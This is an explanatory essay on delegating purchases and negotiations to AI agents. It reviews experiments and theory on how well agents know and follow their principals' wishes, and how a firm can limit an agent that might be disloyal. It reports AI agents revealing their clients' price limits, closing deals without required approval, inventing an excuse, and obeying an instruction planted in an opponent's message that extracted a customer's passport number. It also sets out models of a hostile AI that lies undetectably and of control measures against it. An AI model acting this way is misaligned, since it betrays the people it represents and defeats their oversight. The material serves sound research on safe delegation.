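The scoring formula is the hardest part of an acceptance rule. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests whether agents in a simulated shop with over a million products can find out which features and options a user wants, the user's maximum budget, and sometimes which second-best features would do. An acceptance rule needs all of this plus a price for each shortfall, such as $50 for an hour less of battery life, which many users would struggle to give.

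A maximum budget can't replace the minimum score. A $1,300 budget would let the agent buy a $1,290 laptop that leaves the user only $10 better off, while the rule in the table requires a gain of at least $300. To choose that figure, the user could find the best score available in each past week's listings and take the middle one. This gives her the one-half guarantee if the listings are independent and next week's resemble the earlier ones. If she doesn't want to go without a laptop half the time, she can choose a lower figure, but then she needs some idea of the agent's taste to know how much she will lose by doing so.

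She should also keep the minimum from the sellers, because the guarantee assumes that they don't adjust their offers to it.

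## How well do AI negotiators know and follow their principals' wishes?

In delegation theory, an agent should get more discretion the more it knows and the less its preferences differ from its principal's. Researchers have begun to measure both factors in AI negotiators. They have also measured how well the agents bargain, since most of the theory simply assumes that they bargain competently.

When a firm gets a poor service contract from its agent, the right limit on the agent depends on what went wrong. The agent may not have known that the firm needs repairs within four hours. It may have known, but signed a contract that didn't promise them. Or it may have picked the right contract but paid $2,000 more than the supplier would have accepted. A spending cap won't get the firm its four-hour repairs, and an agent that bargains badly won't improve with a longer briefing.

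### A week of trading without human approval

The fullest test with real goods so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company set up a market for used belongings among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee's answers became the instructions for a Claude agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system. They never asked their principals questions or sought their approval, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

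Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees later met to exchange the goods. Its agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 favours neither side, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

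People did better with the stronger model. In the table, the *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
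| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A weaker agent cost its user roughly 12% or 13% of the average price of $20.05 on each trade. In the most striking case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that it may have overestimated the price effects if Opus was better at finding promising trades, though users would also benefit from that.

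The people with the weaker model did not notice. Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them without knowing which model had produced each one. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily arise by chance. They also rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06. A group of 28 is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. But people would easily miss the difference, since someone who sells a bike for $38 cannot know that another agent would have got $65.

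Instructions about style had little effect on prices. Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, while one wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the difference was not significant once Anthropic adjusted for this. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. The agents could follow instructions about manner. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent played the part. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because participants chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models in the mixed markets at random.

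### What an agent learns from a short briefing

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had inferred his taste very well from a short interview, but it didn't know that he had the board. A spending cap does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because a second snowboard is unwelcome at almost any price. A list of his belongings would have prevented it, as would a rule requiring the agent to ask before any large purchase. Another agent filled gaps in its knowledge by inventing things. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, it excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving house.

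Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel from September, measured how much agents learned about their principals' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 for a random ranking. The result is not far above chance, though Anthropic calls it surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

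A firm's mistakes cost more than a misjudged novel. Suppose an agent picks the better of two service contracts 61% of the time, and a wrong pick costs the firm $1,000. The agent's mistakes cost an average of $390 per choice, compared with $500 for a coin toss. If the firm can make the right choice itself in less than $390 worth of its time, it should choose the contract and leave the agent to find the suppliers and haggle over the price.

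A better briefing might make that unnecessary, but people find it hard to put their wishes into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if it had come to mind. They tested letting the agent see the person's past choices instead.

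Their 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The subjects' bonus could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write clearly. They then made 13 new choices, which Ellis and Huang compared with the predictions of agents running on Claude Opus 4.5:

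| What the agent knew about the person | Share of new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

From a starting point of 65%, past choices added nine percentage points to the agent's knowledge, while written instructions added six. Two past choices from the harder questions were enough to match the instructions. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to the same 13 choices, and it did no better than the agent, at 75%, so the agent seems to have used the choices about as well as a conventional method could. The weak point was the instructions, which averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's descriptions.

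For the service contract, this suggests that the firm should give the agent a few past purchases along with the quotes it turned down, because the agent can learn much less about what the firm values from the purchases alone. The firm should also say which to follow if its written instructions and its purchase record conflict. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

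The agent that saw past choices was more accurate for 46% of subjects, the one with written instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of subjects picked the agent that was more accurate for them, which is not significantly better than guessing. Lotteries are simpler than contracts because every outcome and its probability is on the screen. A firm's past purchases may also reflect needs it no longer has.

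### Agents that know an instruction and break it

An agent can have its principal's wishes in writing and still act against them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated disputes and sales in which an agent acts for a consumer over matters such as refunds, medical bills and used goods. The agent's instructions give it two figures. It may accept any offer at or above the higher figure without asking, must ask the principal about offers between the two, and must never go below the lower one. It also needs the principal's consent to share some documents. A program plays the principal and answers the agent's questions, so asking takes only a turn.

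Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 scenarios each. The models differed enormously:

| What the agent did | Least frequent in any model | Most frequent in any model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a deal worse than the principal's limit | 1% | 26% |
| Made a deal or shared a document without the approval it needed | 2% | 23% |
| Told the other side the principal's limit | 2% | 80% |
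| Obeyed an instruction planted in the other side's message | 5% | 57% |

The last row covers only scenarios that contained a planted instruction. In one, the agent supplied the customer's passport number and home address in response to a request disguised as an automated compliance check.

The models committed at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 48% of their deals. The best model reached the correct outcome without a breach in 75% of scenarios, and the worst in 6%. A simple rule-based program did so in 92%, so the task is feasible, although Liu wrote it with some inside knowledge of how the test labels its documents.

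Nearly all the models were more likely to reveal the limit than to break it. One agent, negotiating a credit from an internet provider, asked for $165 but added in the same message that its client would complain to the authorities unless they agreed on at least $145. The deal closed at $145. To measure the effect of disclosure, Liu added a sentence stating the limit to two models' first messages. When the agent reached a deal without otherwise revealing its limit, the added sentence cost the principal about 30% of the gain a faithful agent could have achieved. That is close to a worst case, because the test's scripted opponent always exploits a disclosed limit.

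The models also sometimes missed changes to their instructions. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit on the third turn, and 13% of the deals made after that met the old limit but not the new one. A firm that cuts its budget during a negotiation should therefore change the limit in its payment system as well as tell the agent.

Larger and newer models may do much better. The largest model in Liu's test had 120 billion parameters, and Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. In TERMS-Bench, the price-bargaining test by Zhang and colleagues, several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no serious rule violations, and the worst of the 13 models had them in about 2% of its negotiations. However, those agents only had to respect a price limit and the rules of the game. They did not have to keep a client's secrets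 or ask for consent, which is where the open-weight models failed most often.

Software can enforce a price limit whatever the agent does. Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a check designed to block unauthorised deals, and the check stopped nearly all of them. It did not affect disclosure, because it did not read the agent's messages. Adding a checklist of the agent's duties to the instructions made no significant difference to faithful outcomes. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, stricter loyalty instructions reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

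The surest way to keep a limit secret is to leave it out of the agent's instructions. The firm's purchasing software could hold the $19,000 cap and answer yes or no to each deal the agent proposes. This would also stop the agent from treating the cap as a target. The agent could still discover the cap by proposing higher and higher prices, so the software should allow only a few attempts. But an agent with no figure may bargain erratically. As a compromise, the firm could tell the agent that its limit is $17,000 and have it ask about anything above that. If the agent then reveals its limit, the supplier learns a figure $2,000 below the real one.

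### Delay, needless concessions and deals worse than none

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares AI negotiators with the game-theoretic solution for two fully rational bargainers. In its supply-chain game, a buyer and a seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

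Both sides had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money. The three weakest models, which included GPT-4o-mini, accepted such deals in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max). An agent in this game has to work out expected sales to tell whether a contract is profitable, so the weak models may have miscalculated rather than ignored the instruction. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for models below a certain level of ability, which would address either problem.

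Delay was common but not necessarily harmful. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for the rational benchmark. If delay doesn't reduce a deal's value, their deals achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain. But the game also gave each side a patience figure, and a figure of 0.9 means that a deal loses a tenth of its value with every extra round. Counting those losses, the agents achieved only 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark.

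Liang and Xu treat the cost of delay as a stress test, because a round between two AI agents takes seconds. A firm that signs one contract a year loses nothing by waiting two more rounds, unless the supplier's offer is about to expire. Cutting the agent off early could be a mistake. The flagship models took 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9% of the possible gain in their deals, while the weakest models took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%.

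Which side got the larger share of the gain depended heavily on which company made the model. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. In matches between flagships from different companies, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain as a seller. Project Deal suggested that stronger models get better terms, but Anthropic compared only its own models. Liang and Xu found the same pattern among OpenAI's models, where replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the buyer cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. The pattern did not hold across companies. A firm should therefore test a model in the role it will play, because even a capable model that does well as a buyer may do badly as a seller.

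Liang and Xu also found that the patience figures accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced. The figures ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and smaller changes might have mattered less. The large effect of these instructions seems to conflict with Project Deal, and with Project Swap, where Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. But unlike an instruction to "negotiate hard", a patience figure changes which offers are worth accepting, and in this game the other side knew the figure too. Project Deal fits this explanation, since aggressive sellers seem to have got higher prices because of the asking prices they gave, not their tone. A firm that wants a tougher agent should probably give it an opening price, a target and a competing quote instead of telling it to be tough.

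Needless concessions are harder to prevent with instructions. In TERMS-Bench, a fixed program sets the other side's prices, and a language model only puts each decision into words. Zhang and colleagues compared opponents whose messages revealed their attitude with similar opponents whose messages hid it. All 13 models captured less value when the messages revealed the opponent's attitude, by between 1 and 6 percentage points, even though this information should have helped them. According to Zhang and colleagues, warm messages led the agents to concede too much, and pressure made their play erratic.

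The agents also made poor use of better information. At every round, the researchers gave them the exact probabilities of each type of opponent, worked out from the negotiation so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap to the best possible play. Telling it the opponent's true type, including its reservation price, closed the whole gap, so the model could use a fact about its opponent but had trouble acting on probabilities. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gained little even from knowing the true type.

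These differences are large enough to matter for a single purchase. If the supplier would accept $12,000 and the firm would pay up to $16,000, there is $4,000 to divide. At the rates in TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 would win about $2,800 of it for the firm and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro about $2,100. A crude program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer would win about $1,500, and GPT-4o-mini about $750.

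A spending cap matched to the agent's bias only partly corrects bad bargaining, because the agent can still overpay for a small contract. Limiting how the agent arrives at a price is more useful. The firm can require three quotes for the same package, let the agent buy only at listed prices, or supply a reference price. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with price histories for real Amazon products, revealing messages did less harm with all eleven models they tried, apparently because the agents had a public price to refer to.

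### Finding out which fault an agent has

The firm can separate the three faults with a mock purchase in which it knows the right answer. Suppose the right package is available for as little as $13,000, but the agent buys a bigger package for $16,000 that the supplier would have sold for $14,800. Of the $3,000 overspend, $1,200 comes from bad bargaining and $1,800 from choosing the wrong package. To find out why the agent chose the wrong package, the firm repeats the exercise with its needs spelled out in full.

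| Result of the mock purchase | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the right package once the firm spells out its needs | It did not know the wish | Show it past choices, and have it ask before it settles on a package |
| The agent picks the wrong package even then | It does not follow the wish | Have software check each order against the firm's requirements |
| The agent picks the right package but overpays | It bargains badly | Require several quotes or listed prices |

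One agent may well have all three faults, and a single purchase can go wrong by chance, so the firm should run the exercise many times with different needs and suppliers. It should also read the messages, because an agent can give away the firm's limit in a negotiation that happens to end well. The exercise is informative only if the agent treats a mock purchase like a real one.

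## What limits make sense if the agent might not be loyal at all?

The $19,000 cap on the service contract works because the agent's goals are close to the firm's. An agent biased toward spending $1,000 too much still buys a useful contract. An agent working against the firm could obey the cap and still spend all $19,000 on a supplier that never sends anyone to repair a machine.

An AI agent can do this without being malicious. Its training may have given it a goal that conflicts with its user's, or a supplier may have taken control of it with planted instructions. Every model in Liu's tests sometimes obeyed such instructions. A firm that can't tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one has to set limits that make sense for both.

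### How sure must the firm be?

Suppose a loyal agent would save the firm $500 on a $10,000 purchase, and a disloyal one would lose the whole $10,000. If *p* is the probability that the agent is loyal, the firm's average gain from delegating is

500*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*).

This is positive only if *p* is above 10,000/10,500, or about 95%. More generally, if a loyal agent earns the firm *G* and a disloyal one costs it *L*, the probability of loyalty must be above *L*/(*L* + *G*).

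| Arrangement | Gain if loyal | Loss if disloyal | Loyalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 purchase, no protection | $500 | $10,000 | 95% |
| $1,000 purchase, no protection | $50 | $1,000 | 95% |
| $10,000 purchase, refunds limit the loss | $500 | $2,000 | 80% |
| $10,000 purchase, a $100 service holds the money until delivery | $400 | $500 | 56% |

Shrinking the purchase to a tenth divides both the gain and the loss by ten, so the firm must be just as sure of its agent's loyalty as before. Refunds reduce only the loss, and they are worth having even for a firm that already trusts its agent. If the agent is 98% likely to be loyal, delegation gains the firm $290 on average without refunds and $450 with them.

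A spending limit can still help a firm that could not survive losing $10,000 but might reasonably risk $1,000 at the same odds. A limit also helps when it blocks access to money that a loyal agent would never need. If the agent can draw on an account holding $50,000, the firm has to be 99% sure the agent is loyal. Limiting the agent to the $10,000 it needs for the purchase reduces the required confidence to 95%. Lowering the limit below $10,000 leaves the required confidence at 95%.

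The protection must not depend on the agent, because a disloyal agent could pick a supplier that promises refunds and never pays them, or let the deadline for a claim pass. The firm should get its refunds through its bank or a payment service, and make the claims itself.

### A hostile agent that has to look honest

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study how much harm a hostile AI can do when a decision-maker can check its reports against known facts. She chooses which patients to treat, and knows from past data what share of them will benefit, but not which ones. The AI knows which ones, and it wants either to help her or to do as much harm as possible. A hostile AI can lie about individual patients, but she will detect the lie if its report doesn't match the known share.

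Their opening example applies equally to purchases. Suppose a firm has 100 offers and knows that 40 are good and 60 are bad. It gains $100 by accepting a good offer and loses $100 by accepting a bad one. The firm lets the AI sort the offers by one characteristic, such as whether the supplier is local. Forty offers come from local suppliers and, as it happens, those are the 40 good ones.

A loyal AI reports this, and the firm gains $4,000. A hostile AI instead reports that none of the local offers are good and that two thirds of the other 60 are. That also makes 40 good offers, so the firm can't detect the lie from its records. The firm accepts all 60 bad offers and loses $6,000.

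The firm can reduce the damage by letting the AI use only a characteristic that singles out a small group, say 19 offers. To get the firm to accept the other 81, a hostile AI would have to claim that at least half of them, more than 40, were good, which the firm knows to be false. The AI can therefore mislead the firm about at most 19 offers, and the worst loss falls to $1,900. But a loyal AI can pick out only 19 good offers, so the best possible gain also falls to $1,900.

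If the firm weights the best and worst cases by the probability that the AI is loyal or hostile, it should use the 40-offer characteristic when the probability of hostility is below about one third. It should restrict the AI to the small group when that probability is between one third and one half, and ignore the AI when it is above one half.

The middle course is unavailable when fewer than a third of the offers are good, because a hostile AI can no longer make the larger group look worth accepting. Suppose 30 of the 100 offers are good and the firm will tolerate at most 10 bad purchases. It can let the AI single out 10 offers, which cuts both the possible harm and the possible benefit by two thirds. The odds stay the same, as with the smaller purchase, so a firm that cares only about its average result should give the AI full scope if loyalty is more than 50% likely and none otherwise.

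### Limiting what the agent can find out

In a rewritten version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the decision-maker fix how many patients to treat, while the AI chooses which ones. In the example with 40 good offers, a firm that orders the AI to accept exactly 40 still gains $4,000 if the AI is loyal, and loses at most $4,000 instead of $6,000 if it is hostile. The firm can also check a quota by counting, without understanding how the AI made its choices.

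Further lowering the quota reduces the best and worst cases equally. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that such limits on their own "do not make delegation safer per unit of upside". Limiting the AI's information can make delegation safer in this sense.

They give an example that is equivalent to 180 offers, of which 80 are good, with the same $100 gains and losses:

| Limits on the AI | Gain if loyal | Loss if hostile | Loyalty needed |
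|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 80 offers, using any information | $8,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
| Accept 30 offers, using any information | $3,000 | $3,000 | 50% |
| Accept 30 offers, using restricted information | $3,000 | $1,000 | 25% |

In the last row, the AI can identify 30 offers that are certain to be good, but it can't identify any group in which fewer than a third are good. A loyal AI accepts those 30. The worst a hostile AI can do is accept 30 of the others, 10 of which are good.

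The restriction deliberately limits one kind of evidence more than the other. When most offers are bad, the firm refuses them by default, and a loyal AI adds value by finding the exceptions. It doesn't need to know which of the remaining offers are worst, but a hostile AI would need to know this to choose the most harmful ones. The firm might therefore show the AI which suppliers have passed a strict audit and withhold the list of those that have failed to deliver. When most offers are good, the firm should do the reverse, showing the AI clear evidence against an offer but only weak evidence in favour.

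This would be hard to arrange for an AI buyer with web access, because it could look up the failed suppliers itself. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the decision-maker can limit the information however she likes, and they leave open how she would work out the limits for real data. A firm can get similar protection more simply by removing bad suppliers from the list before the agent starts.

Fudenberg and Liang also ask where to rely on the AI first. In their example with three age groups, treatment helps 10% of one group, 44% of another and 70% of the third. As the decision-maker worries more about hostility, she should stop relying on the AI for the 10% group first, then the 70% group, and finally the 44% group. She starts with the group farthest from 50%, the point at which treating everyone and treating no one are equally good. A firm should likewise first take back the decisions where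 its own default is nearly always right, since even a loyal agent can add little there.

### Every decision, or only some?

Firms also have to decide which kinds of decision to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares a principal who would let an agent make any decision with one who delegates only certain kinds. The principal may be unsure of the agent's beliefs as well as its values.

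A proof shows that a principal can rationally hand over every decision only if she would side with the agent after learning what it believes and wants. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one option to another, the agent must prefer it too. A single exception breaks the condition, because "every decision" includes a choice between exactly those two options. If an agent agrees with a firm about everything except contract length, preferring three years when the firm prefers one, the firm should keep that choice for itself.

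Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires much less agreement. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of betting on rain by buying a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, and the principal believes the agent is far too cautious, so that rain is certain when the agent says 60% and impossible when the agent says 40%.

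At 55 cents, the principal would refuse the ticket, but the agent buys it when it says 60%, and only then, so she gains 45 cents each time. At 45 cents, she would always buy, while the agent avoids the losing tickets. Below 40 cents or above 60 cents, the agent does what she would have done. She should therefore let it handle these bets at every price, even though she thinks the agent is wrong to refuse a 90-cent ticket after saying 60%.

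That disagreement would matter if she also handed over more complicated bets. Suppose a 90-cent ticket is void whenever the agent says 40%. She would buy it, since by her own beliefs it can't lose, but the agent would refuse.

The rain example involves different beliefs, but an agent with different aims can also be worth using if it has access to better options, which Herrmann and colleagues call greater reach. They imagine Alice, who can open any of three boxes of prizes and penalties, and Bob, who can open the same three and two better ones. If every box within a person's reach is equally likely to come up, Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob gains 1.90. Alice does better by using Bob even if he keeps 1 for himself each time.

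Herrmann and colleagues point out that delegation can benefit the principal even when the agent tries to do harm, provided that the agent's worst option is better than the best the principal could do alone. A firm can sometimes arrange this by restricting the agent's options. Suppose the firm would pay $10,000 for a contract on its own, and it limits the agent to vetted suppliers that offer the same contract for $9,800 or less, with payment on delivery. If the agent must buy exactly one contract, even a hostile agent saves the firm at least $200. If the firm hasn't ruled out the bad options, letting the agent contact thousands of suppliers is dangerous, because it can look for the worst of them.

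### Does planning for hostility waste a good agent?

One objection is that most agents will be loyal, and these limits prevent them from doing much of what they could. In the example with 180 offers, choosing the safest row of the table gives up $5,000 of a possible $8,000. The danger may also be smaller than it is in the models. Fudenberg and Liang's hostile AI knows everything and does the greatest harm it can, while a real agent that has gone wrong may only buy too much or favour one supplier.

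The objection is right about heavy restrictions on an agent the firm has good reason to trust, and the theory supports it. Under Fudenberg and Liang's formula, the firm with 180 offers should withhold no information unless the agent is more than about 28% likely to be hostile. Above that, it should tighten the restrictions gradually as the probability rises, and stop using the AI only when it reaches 90%. These figures assume that a bad purchase costs as much as a good one gains. If a disloyal agent can lose 20 times what a loyal one saves, the firm should start restricting it at a much lower probability of hostility.

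Good protection can also have few drawbacks. Refunds take nothing from a loyal agent, and limits on advice can do little harm if they apply only to extreme cases. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an adviser that is truthful with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. It shows that the best policy is to follow moderate reports exactly and to treat more extreme ones as if they were at the edge of the trusted range.

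Suppose a firm asks its agent how likely its main supplier is to fail, and moves that share of its orders to a second supplier. Before asking, the firm considers every probability equally likely, and the harm from moving the wrong share grows with the square of the error. If the agent is 90% likely to be truthful, Dworczak and Smolin's conditions imply that the firm should follow any report between 24% and 76%, and treat a report of 95%, for example, as 76%. Compared with following every report, this reduces a truthful agent's value to the firm by only 11% and the greatest harm from a hostile agent by 60%.

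The method works because the firm can make its response larger or smaller. Dworczak and Smolin find that if the firm can only accept or refuse a deal, and has no information of its own about the deal, it should generally either follow the agent's advice completely or ignore it. A firm might therefore do better to let an agent whose loyalty is in doubt adjust the size of an order than to let it decide whether to order.

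All these calculations require the probability that the agent is loyal, which a firm seldom knows. It could try to estimate it from the agent's past behaviour or from tests. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, study tests in which the AI can't tell whether a task is real. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) doesn't assume that the designer knows what the AI can do or what it wants.

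Until it has a reliable estimate of the agent's loyalty, the firm can assume a level of confidence and calculate the largest loss it should risk. For a $500 saving, a firm that is 60% sure its agent is loyal should delegate only if the possible loss is below $750. At 80% the limit is $2,000, and at 90% it is $4,500.

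## Who really decides when the human keeps the last word?

A firm that doubts its agent's loyalty can insist on signing every deal itself. The firm then keeps formal authority, the right to decide, but its real authority over what it buys depends on how much it knows when the agent presents a contract.

### A principal and an agent who both do research

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and her agent can carry out one project or none. For the service contract, a project would be one supplier's package. There are at least three possible projects, and they all look the same at first. Neither side would pick one blindly, because at least one would be very bad for the principal and at least one would be very bad for the agent.

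Each side chooses how much effort to put into research, which reveals either all the payoffs or nothing. If the principal's research succeeds, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent suggests. If only the agent's research succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If both fail, they do nothing. Their average payoffs are

principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *G*(*E*)

agent: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

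| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *E* | The chance that the principal's research succeeds, which rises with her effort |
| *e* | The chance that the agent's research succeeds, which rises with his effort |
| *B* | The principal's gain from her favourite project |
| *b* | The agent's gain from his favourite project |
| *α* | Congruence, the share of *B* that the principal expects from the agent's favourite |
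| *β* | The share of *b* that the agent expects from the principal's favourite |
| *G*(*E*), *g*(*e*) | What the research costs the principal and the agent |

In the simplest version, each side gains from only one project, and *α* is the chance that both gain from the same one. *β* then equals *α*.

Both sides do research until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − *αe*)*B* = the principal's marginal cost of learning

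(1 − *E*)*b* = the agent's marginal cost of learning

If the principal learns nothing, she can still expect *αeB* from relying on the agent. Her own knowledge therefore adds only the rest of *B*, so she does less research when the agent is well informed or shares her interests. The agent's knowledge matters only when the principal has none, which happens with probability 1 − *E*, so he has less reason to do research when she does more. His share *β* doesn't affect how much research he does, because he gets *βb* from an informed principal whether or not he has done any work.

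### When a busier principal does better

Suppose *B* and *b* are both 1, the agent's research costs him *e*²/2, and the principal's costs her *cE*²/2. A higher *c* means that she finds checking harder. The marginal costs are then *e* and *cE*, and the two conditions become 1 − *αe* = *cE* and 1 − *E* = *e*. Solving them gives

*E* = (1 − *α*)/(*c* − *α*) and *e* = (*c* − 1)/(*c* − *α*).

The agent decides when he is informed and the principal is not, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

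| Congruence | Principal's cost of checking, *c* | Principal learns | Agent learns | Agent decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 17% | 83% | 69% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 75% | 25% | 6% | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 39% | 0.39 |

With a congruence of 0.8, the principal gains when checking gets harder. She spends 0.12 less on research, and the projects turn out 0.02 better because the agent works harder once he expects her to leave him alone. With a congruence of 0.4, he also works harder, but mostly to find projects that do little for her. She saves 0.20 on research but loses 0.24 on the projects.

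She could go further and give up the right to decide. In this example the agent would then learn everything and she would do no research, so her payoff would equal the congruence. (The agent learns everything because the example uses a simple formula for effort; Aghion and Tirole assume that perfect knowledge takes too much effort to be worth having.) At a congruence of 0.80, giving up formal authority is better for her than keeping it. At 0.40, it is worse when checking is easy and marginally better when checking is hard. Aghion and Tirole add that a principal should keep the decisions she already knows well from experience, since the agent's initiative matters little there.

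Checking someone's work can motivate them or discourage them. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, point to Apple's designers, who often described Steve Jobs's constant interference as motivating. In their model, the agent finds an idea and the principal investigates whether it is good. Suppose 70% of ideas give both sides a gain of 1, and the other 30% give both a loss of 1. An idea is worth 0.4 to the agent on average if nobody checks it, and 0.7 if the principal rejects the bad ones, so her checking gives him more reason to look for ideas. But if those 30% give the agent a gain of 1 and hurt only the principal, checking lowers an idea's average value to him from 1 to 0.7.

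### Why approve what one does not understand?

In this model, an uninformed principal rationally rubber-stamps the agent's proposal, because it is worth *αB* to her on average and she gains nothing by refusing it.

The principal's signature can still be useful if the agent's proposals are sometimes harmful. Aghion and Tirole give the example of a third project that the agent might want but that would lose the principal money. If the agent can prove what a project is worth, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful one, even though she can't tell which of the others is best. A firm could similarly refuse any service contract that lacks the supplier's own document promising repairs within four hours. The firm still wouldn't know whether it had the best contract, but it would avoid the one it most fears.

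In most firms, the person who signs is an employee with her own reasons to save effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) works out when she will accept an AI's answer instead of finding her own. Suppose being right instead of wrong is worth $50 to her, and she would pay $10 to avoid the effort of solving the problem herself. She will then accept the AI's answer unless she is at least 20 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. Even if she would be right 90% of the time, she will defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time.

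A worker's decision to delegate to an AI may hurt her employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. By default, the model assumes the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. For a worker of moderate speed who is bad at spotting the AI's errors, handing the task over unchecked raises her own payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 and lowers her employer's from 6.75 to 4.9. She benefits because she bears all of the effort of doing the task but only part of the loss from errors, even though she judges the AI's accuracy correctly. The paper also shows that a tiny difference in ability can move a worker from doing every task herself to delegating them all.

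A more accurate AI makes it harder to pay people to check its work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. If an employee values the effort of checking an order at $5 and one order in 20 is wrong, a reward of $100 for each error she catches just covers her effort. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, the reward has to be $5,000.

### What moves control to the agent

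A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. If her cost depends on the total amount of checking she does, then *c* in the example rises in proportion to the number of agents. The increase from 1.2 to 2 could come from going from three agents to five. With fifty agents and a congruence of 0.8, she would find out for herself about roughly 1% of the projects, and the agents would decide 98% of the time. A firm can reach fifty agents much faster with AI than with employees, because it doesn't have to hire anyone.

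Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded. If everyone's behaviour stayed the same, the last subordinate would take up more of the principal's attention than he was worth. The principal still takes him on because, when she is visibly busy, she can't interfere much, and this encourages the other subordinates. Promising to play golf would not have the same effect, since she could always go back to her desk.

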